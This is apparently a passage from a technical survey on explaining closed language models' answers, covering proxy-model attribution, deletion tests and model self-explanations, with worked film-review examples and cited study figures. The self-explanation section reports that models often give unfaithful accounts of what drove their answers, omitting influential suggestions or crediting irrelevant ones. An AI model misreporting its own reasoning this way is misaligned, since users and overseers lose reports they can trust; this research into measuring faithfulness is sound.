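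By these numbers, the complaint appears to have made "mixed" less likely, but its true effect was +.097. The model never wrote "mixed", so the scores depend only on which of the two verdicts it gave and how similar that verdict is to "mixed" according to the comparison model.

Sampling many answers helps because "mixed" then appears among them. With the same similarities, and zero for unlisted words, the expected Shapley values are +.146, +.081 and +.018. These are close to the true values of +.142, +.097 and +.022 because "positive" and "negative" are about equally similar to "mixed", so their effects nearly cancel. If their similarities were .60 and .30, the expected values would be +.278, +.005 and −.008. The complaint would then appear to have almost no influence, although the model being explained hadn't changed.

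For a one-word verdict, counting the sampled answers works better than using similarity. But the same distortion can affect long answers, where counting isn't possible and the true values are unknown.

Long answers have an advantage because they can become more or less similar to the alternative without switching to it. Suppose a doctor wants to know why a model diagnosed flu instead of Lyme disease. Removing one symptom might not change the diagnosis, but the model might stop recommending that the patient check for tick bites. The answer would then be less similar to a reference text about Lyme disease, which would show that the symptom had pointed towards Lyme disease. This comparison measures how much of the answer's content resembles the alternative, not how likely the model was to diagnose Lyme disease.

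Similarity can also rise for the wrong reason. An answer that discusses Lyme disease in detail to rule it out may be closer to the reference text than one that doesn't mention it. An entailment model could reduce this problem by estimating, for each perturbation, the probability that the new answer implies "The patient probably has Lyme disease". An answer that ruled out the disease should then score low, even if it mentioned it often.

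## Using an open model or the model's own account instead

The proxy method uses a second model for almost the whole calculation, whereas a text-similarity score uses one only to compare answers. The customer gets the closed model's answer once, then gives an open model the changed prompts and measures how likely it is to write that same answer. The open model is called the proxy model, and its attributions are used in place of the closed model's. A customer can also ask the closed model which parts of the prompt mattered, which is even cheaper.

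### Borrowing an open model's probabilities

With $y$ for the closed model's answer, the value function is

$$v(S) = \log p_{\text{proxy}}(y \mid S)$$

An open model can score any text, so using one restores the fixed-answer scoring that closed APIs have dropped. It works equally well for words the closed model didn't choose, such as "mixed" or the name of a rare disease. Every token has a probability, there is no sampling noise, and a thousand perturbations require only computing time. In 2023 Shrivastava and colleagues similarly used open models' probabilities as confidence estimates for closed models' answers.

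An open model can stand in for the closed one, but the attribution then explains the open model. The open model also normally scores the answer straight after the prompt, while the closed model may have reasoned before answering.

Suppose an open model assigns the made-up probabilities below to the film review.

| Parts present | Closed model, "positive" | Proxy, "positive" | Proxy, "negative" | Proxy, "mixed" |
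|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | .40 | .60 | .30 | .05 |
| A | .90 | .85 | .08 | .05 |
| B | .05 | .40 | .45 | .05 |
| C | .20 | .15 | .75 | .05 |
| A, B | .55 | .80 | .08 | .10 |
| A, C | .80 | .55 | .15 | .25 |
| B, C | .03 | .10 | .80 | .05 |
| A, B, C | .50 | .50 | .15 | .30 |

The two models have the same most likely answer in all eight rows, and both give "positive" a probability of .50 for the full review, but their Shapley values are quite different.

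| Part | "positive", closed | "positive", proxy | "mixed", closed | "mixed", proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (praise) | +.507 | +.350 | +.142 | +.125 |
| B (complaint) | −.303 | −.100 | +.097 | +.025 |
| C (running time) | −.103 | −.350 | +.022 | +.100 |

The proxy's scores have the right signs, but those for the complaint and the running time are roughly swapped. A customer who relied on them would conclude that the running time counted most against a positive verdict. Comparing the two models' answers, even on every perturbation, would not reveal the mistake.

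### RoPE-LIME: one closed call per answer

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) replaces most of the closed-model calls in gSMILE with runs of an open model. GPT-4o-mini answers the original prompt once. The method then masks parts of the prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model computes the probabilities of the fixed answer's tokens under each masked prompt. The method measures how far these probabilities move from their values under the full prompt, and a weighted regression, as in LIME, divides that movement among the parts of the prompt.

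The regression weights depend on a simplified Word Mover's Distance from the original prompt, computed on representations that include rotary position embeddings (RoPE). RoPE encodes the relative positions of words, so the distance changes less when masking shifts the rest of the text.

Finally, the method takes the absolute value of each coefficient and divides it by the total, which discards the sign. If we did the same to the proxy's Shapley values for "positive", the praise and the running time would each get about 44% of the credit, although one supported the answer and the other opposed it.

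Picov and Goru compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE on 50 general-knowledge questions, after marking the five most influential words in each by hand. Both methods used 60 perturbations, but gSMILE called GPT-4o-mini about 60 times per question, while RoPE-LIME called it once. RoPE-LIME had an F1 score of .51, compared with .37 for gSMILE. F1 combines how many marked words a method finds with how few others it includes. The probability that a marked word outscored an unmarked one was .56 for RoPE-LIME and .43 for gSMILE.

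By that last measure, RoPE-LIME was only slightly better than guessing, and gSMILE was worse than guessing. gSMILE scored .84 or higher on the same measure in its own tests, so the score evidently depends heavily on the choice of questions and labels.

A second test used HotpotQA, where annotators have marked the sentences that support each answer. It compared leave-one-out with Sparse-K, RoPE-LIME's way of choosing perturbations. For questions with 9 to 11 sentences, the F1 score was .46 for Sparse-K and .27 for leave-one-out. With two or three sentences, the scores were much closer, at .93 and .85. These results somewhat overstate Sparse-K's performance, because the paper reports the best of up to 18 settings tried for each group of questions.

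Picov and Goru also say that the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of parts. Their formula is $N = c \log K$, but in four of the five groups the best setting made $c$ equal to the number of parts. The number of runs then grows slightly faster than the number of parts. This growth matters less than it would with a closed model, since the runs happen on the customer's own machine.

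Neither test looks at whether the marked text influenced GPT-4o-mini, so both share the weakness of gSMILE's own test with labelled words.

### Screening a proxy before relying on it

In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) test their proxies against the closed model, with one check for the whole task and another for each prompt.

For the task check, the customer picks prompts on which the two models give the same answer and explains each one twice, once with 1,000 perturbations of the proxy and once with 1,000 of the closed model. Each explanation is a linear formula, as in LIME. Its fidelity, $q$, is the share of perturbed prompts for which the formula predicts the closed model's own answer. For prompt $i$ the customer computes

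$$d_i = q_{\text{proxy}}(x_i) - 0.9\, q_{\text{closed}}(x_i)$$

and keeps adding prompts, up to 50, until the 95% confidence interval for the average lies entirely above or below zero. If it lies above, the proxy's explanations have at least 90% of the fidelity of the closed model's own, and the proxy passes.

After that, the customer makes one call to the closed model for each new prompt to check whether it agrees with the proxy. If it does, the customer uses the proxy's explanation. If not, the customer pays for 1,000 calls to the closed model.

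The study covered 12 models, and GPT-4o was the most expensive target. The table gives the fidelity of LIME explanations, measured on GPT-4o's answers to perturbed prompts.

| Task | From GPT-4o itself | From Qwen 2.5 7B | From Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST) | 91.7% | 89.6% | 86.4% |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 88.0% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Short factual answers (Natural Questions) | 97.7% | 89.4% | 91.5% |

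Checking that the two models agreed made a large difference on hard questions. In high-school chemistry, explanations from the 7B model predicted GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time on all questions and 73.4% on questions where both models gave the same answer. GPT-4o's own explanations predicted its answers 80.4% of the time.

The framework cut the cost of explaining GPT-4o by an average of 90.5%. That figure matches the paper's cost ratios if running a proxy on the customer's own machine counts as free. The same ratios give savings of about 87% if the customer rents the best proxy through an API. Savings were smallest on MMLU.

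Liu and colleagues then used the explanations to edit GPT-4o's prompts, which is better evidence than fidelity alone. In one test, they removed the lowest-ranked example questions from a prompt while GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they could remove 70% of the examples using the proxy's ranking, 76% using GPT-4o's own and 59% at random. In another test, they added misleading examples until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then deleted every example with a negative score. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physics, accuracy recovered to 90.7% with the proxy's scores and 91.5% with GPT-4o's, compared with 79.6% when they deleted examples at random.

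So a screened proxy can find useless or harmful examples in a prompt, but it's less certain to rank the influential parts correctly, because the fidelity score counts only answers. We can see this in the film review by fitting a line, with equal weights, to each model's choice between "positive" and "negative" after rescaling the two probabilities to add up to one. The closed model's own line predicts seven of its eight answers, missing the empty review, while the proxy's line predicts all eight. The proxy would pass this check with a better score than the closed model, but its explanation would still rank the complaint and the running time in the wrong order.

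The procedure was also easier to run on GPT-4o than it would be on the strongest models of late 2026, because GPT-4o returned log-probabilities, which Liu and colleagues used to explain GPT-4o directly. With a text-only API, the customer would have to build those explanations from labels or repeated samples. The agreement check also treats both models as deterministic. At a fixed temperature of 1, the closed model answers "positive" to the full film review only half the time, so the check would reject the proxy the other half of the time because of random sampling alone.

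### Training a small network on the closed model's answers

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a small network on about 20,000 prompts and answers collected from the target model, instead of using an existing language model. The network gives each prompt-answer pair a number called its energy, which should be low when the two belong together. They train it on both real pairs and mismatched ones, such as a fragment of an answer with a fragment of a different prompt, or the right prompt with an answer written by a human or a different model.

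A second network, the interpreter, learns to pick the prompt sentences behind a chosen sentence of the answer. Its training minimises

$$E(\text{kept}, y) - E(\text{left out}, y) + \lambda\,\lVert m \rVert_1$$

where $E$ is the energy, $y$ is the chosen sentence, and $m$ holds the weights between 0 and 1 that the interpreter gives the prompt sentences. The kept sentences should fit the answer, the rest should fit it badly, and the last term favours short selections. From time to time, the procedure can also send the shortened prompts to the target model and update the energy network with the new answers.

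Once trained, the interpreter explains an answer without calling the closed model. LIME needed 1,000 calls for each prompt in this study, so the interpreter uses fewer calls overall than LIME after 20 prompts. But leave-one-out takes only 16 calls on a typical prompt of 15 sentences if the output is stable, and the interpreter needs 1,250 such prompts to break even with it. Training also takes about 30 hours on two modest GPUs, and the customer has to repeat it for another model or another kind of task.

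To test the method, Rezaee and colleagues had models write short biographies from lists of facts. They gave the model only the selected sentences, then everything except those sentences, and measured how strongly each new biography implied the target sentence. If the selection is good, the first biography should imply the target sentence more strongly than the second, so a larger gap between the two scores is better. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, which they treated as closed, also show how much LIME gains from log-probabilities.

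| Method | What it needs from the model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| LIME with log-probabilities | log-probabilities | .149 |
| LIME with BERTScore | text | .131 |
| Leave-one-out | log-probabilities | .123 |
| Ratings by Gemini 2.5 Flash | text | .120 |
| Energy-based method | text, before use | .108 |
| Ratings by Llama itself | text | .066 |
| Random sentences | nothing | −.244 |

Log-probabilities raised LIME's gap by only .018, and the scores varied by about .01 between runs. On Gemma 2 9B, removing the sentences that LIME chose with log-probabilities lowered the target sentence's score to .547, slightly further than removing those it chose from text, which lowered it to .589. These small differences are encouraging for anyone limited to text, but the task favours text scores because each sentence of a biography repeats the facts it depends on.

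The energy-based method does well only by this measure. When Rezaee and colleagues graded by embedding similarity, its gap on Llama was .023, compared with .301 for text-only LIME. When they graded by log-likelihood, its gap was .124 and LIME's was .421.

### Agreement on answers and agreement on reasons

The proxy method assumes that models that give similar answers also depend on the prompt in similar ways. RoPE-LIME's tests don't check this assumption. The study of the energy-based method ran a deletion test on Llama and Gemma, but for GPT-4o-mini, the only truly closed target, it just compared its choices with other models' ratings.

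Chlenski and colleagues tested the assumption directly on yes-or-no questions. For every pair of models, they computed $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a linear function of the other's can account for. They computed it for both the models' preferences between the two answers and their attributions, which measure how much removing each sentence changed that preference. Between an open and a closed model, the median $r^2$ was .67 for preferences and .40 for attributions, and the highest for attributions was .56. Every pair of models in this test agreed less on attributions than on preferences.

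Part of the difference comes from the questions having right answers. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o had an $r^2$ of .66 on preferences overall, but only .42 on the true statements and .35 on the false ones when Chlenski and colleagues analyzed them separately. Both models classified most statements correctly, which alone makes their outputs similar. Where both models answered correctly, attributions agreed better than preferences. The warning is therefore mainly against using matching answers as evidence for a proxy, since they show that it has learned the same facts but reveal little about which parts of the prompt affect its output.

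The attention patterns inside the open proxy models, which show how much each position draws on earlier ones, predicted almost nothing about which sentences mattered to a closed model (median $r^2$ of .001). This was true even though the patterns were very similar across the open models (median $r^2$ of .90).

Closely related models agreed most. For two Llama models of the same size from successive versions, the $r^2$ on attributions was .83. An open model from the closed model's vendor might therefore be a better proxy than a model from another vendor with higher test scores, although the smallest Qwen model agreed poorly on preferences even with larger Qwen models.

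### Deleting the top-ranked parts

A customer can test a proxy's explanation on the closed model by deleting the parts of the prompt that the explanation ranks highest, sending the shortened prompt and seeing whether the answer changes.

Researchers routinely do this with open models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses a deletion test much like MExGen's, deleting whole sentences and recording the probability of the output at each step. With a closed model, researchers can replace the probability with a measure of how often the model repeats its answer or, for long answers, with a similarity or entailment score.

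According to the proxy's scores, deleting the running time from the film review should make "positive" more likely than deleting the complaint would. The customer asks the closed model for 100 verdicts on each shortened review. About 55 are "positive" without the running time and about 80 without the complaint. That difference is about four standard errors, so 200 calls are enough to show that the proxy ranks the two deletions in the wrong order.

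Longer prompts need a control, since deleting any sentence can change the answer. The customer can delete the one, two and three highest-ranked sentences, and then the same numbers of randomly chosen sentences. With 50 answers for each version and for the original prompt, this takes 350 calls. If the answer stays the same equally often after both kinds of deletion, the ranking has not identified what influenced the closed model's answer. Deleting several sentences together also detects the effect of repeated information, which deleting them one by one would miss.

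Passing the test shows that the highest-scoring parts matter, but not that the explanation has found every part that matters or ranked the rest correctly.

### Asking the model what mattered

Asking a model to explain its answer takes one call and returns readable prose, but the model can write a plausible explanation without any record of what caused the answer.

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) examined two small Llama models on multiple-choice questions. They computed one attribution for the answer and another for the explanation the model wrote afterwards. If the explanation draws on whatever drove the answer, the same words should matter for both. Over more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations, the average rank correlation between the two attributions was .11 to .22 with LIME and .39 to .46 with integrated gradients, a method that needs access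 to the network's internals.

The result depends heavily on the attribution method. Out of five explanations of the same answer, LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same one highest about a fifth of the time, the rate expected by chance. Admoni and colleagues also trained the models to write explanations that better matched the attributions, but the gains were largely limited to the attribution method used for training.

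This test concerns the words that made the model write its explanation, which may differ from the words the explanation names. A more direct test is to ask the model which part of its input matters most, then check the answer by measurement. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B four documents per question and asked which one would change its decision most if removed. It found the correct answer by leave-one-out, which removes each document in turn. The model named the right document on 26% of 200 questions, about as often as guessing would.

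Newer models don't do much better. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven frontier models factual questions that included a user's suggested answer. Each model had to end its response with a line naming what it had relied on. The researchers also asked each question without the suggestion to see whether it had changed the answer. Nine of the models named only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini named 71%, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 had the best balance, naming 55% of the suggestions that had changed its answer and 23% of those that hadn't.

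To combine both kinds of error, Zhou and colleagues averaged the share of influential suggestions that a model credited and the share of irrelevant ones that it didn't. Guessing scores .50 on this measure, and the eleven models scored between .50 and .66. A rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scored .76 to .89 in their tests, and anyone can apply that rule without asking the model anything. (The rule works because models seldom adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. It fails when the suggestion was right.)

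In the same study, fine-tuning open models on correct statements about their own answers raised Qwen3 8B's score from .49 to .86. Training a model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning gave a score of .74 for the reasoning but left the score for the final answer at .50. Customers usually can't retrain a closed model this way, and a stricter instruction didn't produce the same improvement in the open models.

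*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers evidence in favour of self-explanations, arguing that they help people predict how a model will behave on related inputs. It reports that about 7% of frontier models' explanations were highly misleading, compared with about 15% for two very small models. It also attributes some of the apparent failures to randomness in the models' answers. An explanation can thus be useful for prediction even if it doesn't name the sentence that changed a particular answer.

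In the energy-based study, Gemini's ratings of the sentences in Llama's prompts explained Llama better than Llama's own ratings did. But Gemma's ratings of its own prompts had a gap of .289, the best of any text-only method on that model and better than the energy-based method's .228. When the study graded by embedding similarity, Llama's and Gemma's self-ratings both had negative gaps.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model to explain its answer can also change how well it answers. The customer can avoid this by getting the answer first and asking for the explanation in a later message.

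### Asking how likely another answer was

A customer can also ask the model to estimate the probability of the verdict "mixed". *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) provides a suitable prompt, with instructions to propose up to four answers, always including "None of the above", and to give them confidence scores that add up to one.

The study grades these answers by whether they are correct, as most research on stated confidence does. Attribution needs the probability that the model would write the answer, which can differ widely from the probability that the answer is correct. For example, a model might give a 60% probability that a review counts as mixed by ordinary standards, but write "mixed" 28% of the time.

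*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives reason to doubt that models' descriptions match their behaviour. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tries to remove this mismatch by training, comparing how often each outcome appears among a model's responses with a distribution stated in the prompt. This teaches the model to follow probabilities it is given rather than to report its own.

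Repeated sampling is enough to test a stated probability. If the model's stated probability of "mixed" is .10 but 28 of 100 sampled verdicts on the full review are "mixed", the stated value is about four standard errors too low.

Some errors in the model's stated probabilities do little harm to an attribution. If the model always overstated the probability of "mixed" by .05, the differences between versions of the review would still be right, and so would the scores. If it always stated half the true probability, every score would halve but the ranking would stay the same. But if it stated .15 whatever the review contained, every part of the review would score zero. The customer should therefore compare the stated probabilities with actual frequencies on several versions of the prompt, including some where the answer is clearly different.

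### When an edit can check a stated reason

A customer can test a model's stated reason if it refers to something in the prompt that the customer can remove or replace, and if it implies that the answer would then change. "I said 'positive' because the review praises the acting" is testable. "I said 'positive' because the overall tone is warm" is harder to test, because no single edit removes the tone and leaves everything else in place. A reason based on the model's general knowledge can't be tested this way.

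Zhou and colleagues remove the named information and collect four new answers. If the original answer followed the information and at most one of the new ones still does, they count the information as influential. If three or four do, they count it as not influential, and if two do, they leave the case undecided.

For the film review, the rule would confirm the praise as a reason for "positive" in 99% of tests. But it does badly with the running time. When the running time is removed, the model still answers "positive" 55% of the time, yet in 24% of tests at most one of four answers is "positive" by chance. The rule would then count the running time as a reason for "positive", although it slightly lowered that answer's probability. With 40 answers and the same cutoff of a quarter, this would happen in well under 1% of tests. Four answers are more reasonable for factual questions, where a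 model usually gives the same answer each time.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) instead inserts a new factor into a prompt and tests whether the decision changes. A faithful explanation mentions the factor if it changed the decision and leaves it out otherwise.

Some true reasons fail these tests. A reason that the prompt states twice may pass only if the customer removes both statements. A reason can also fail if the model's explanation for "positive" includes having discounted the complaint. Under the rule, the complaint would usually count as irrelevant, even though removing it raises the share of positive verdicts from 50% to 80%. To test such a reason, the customer has to compare how often the answer appears before and after the edit.
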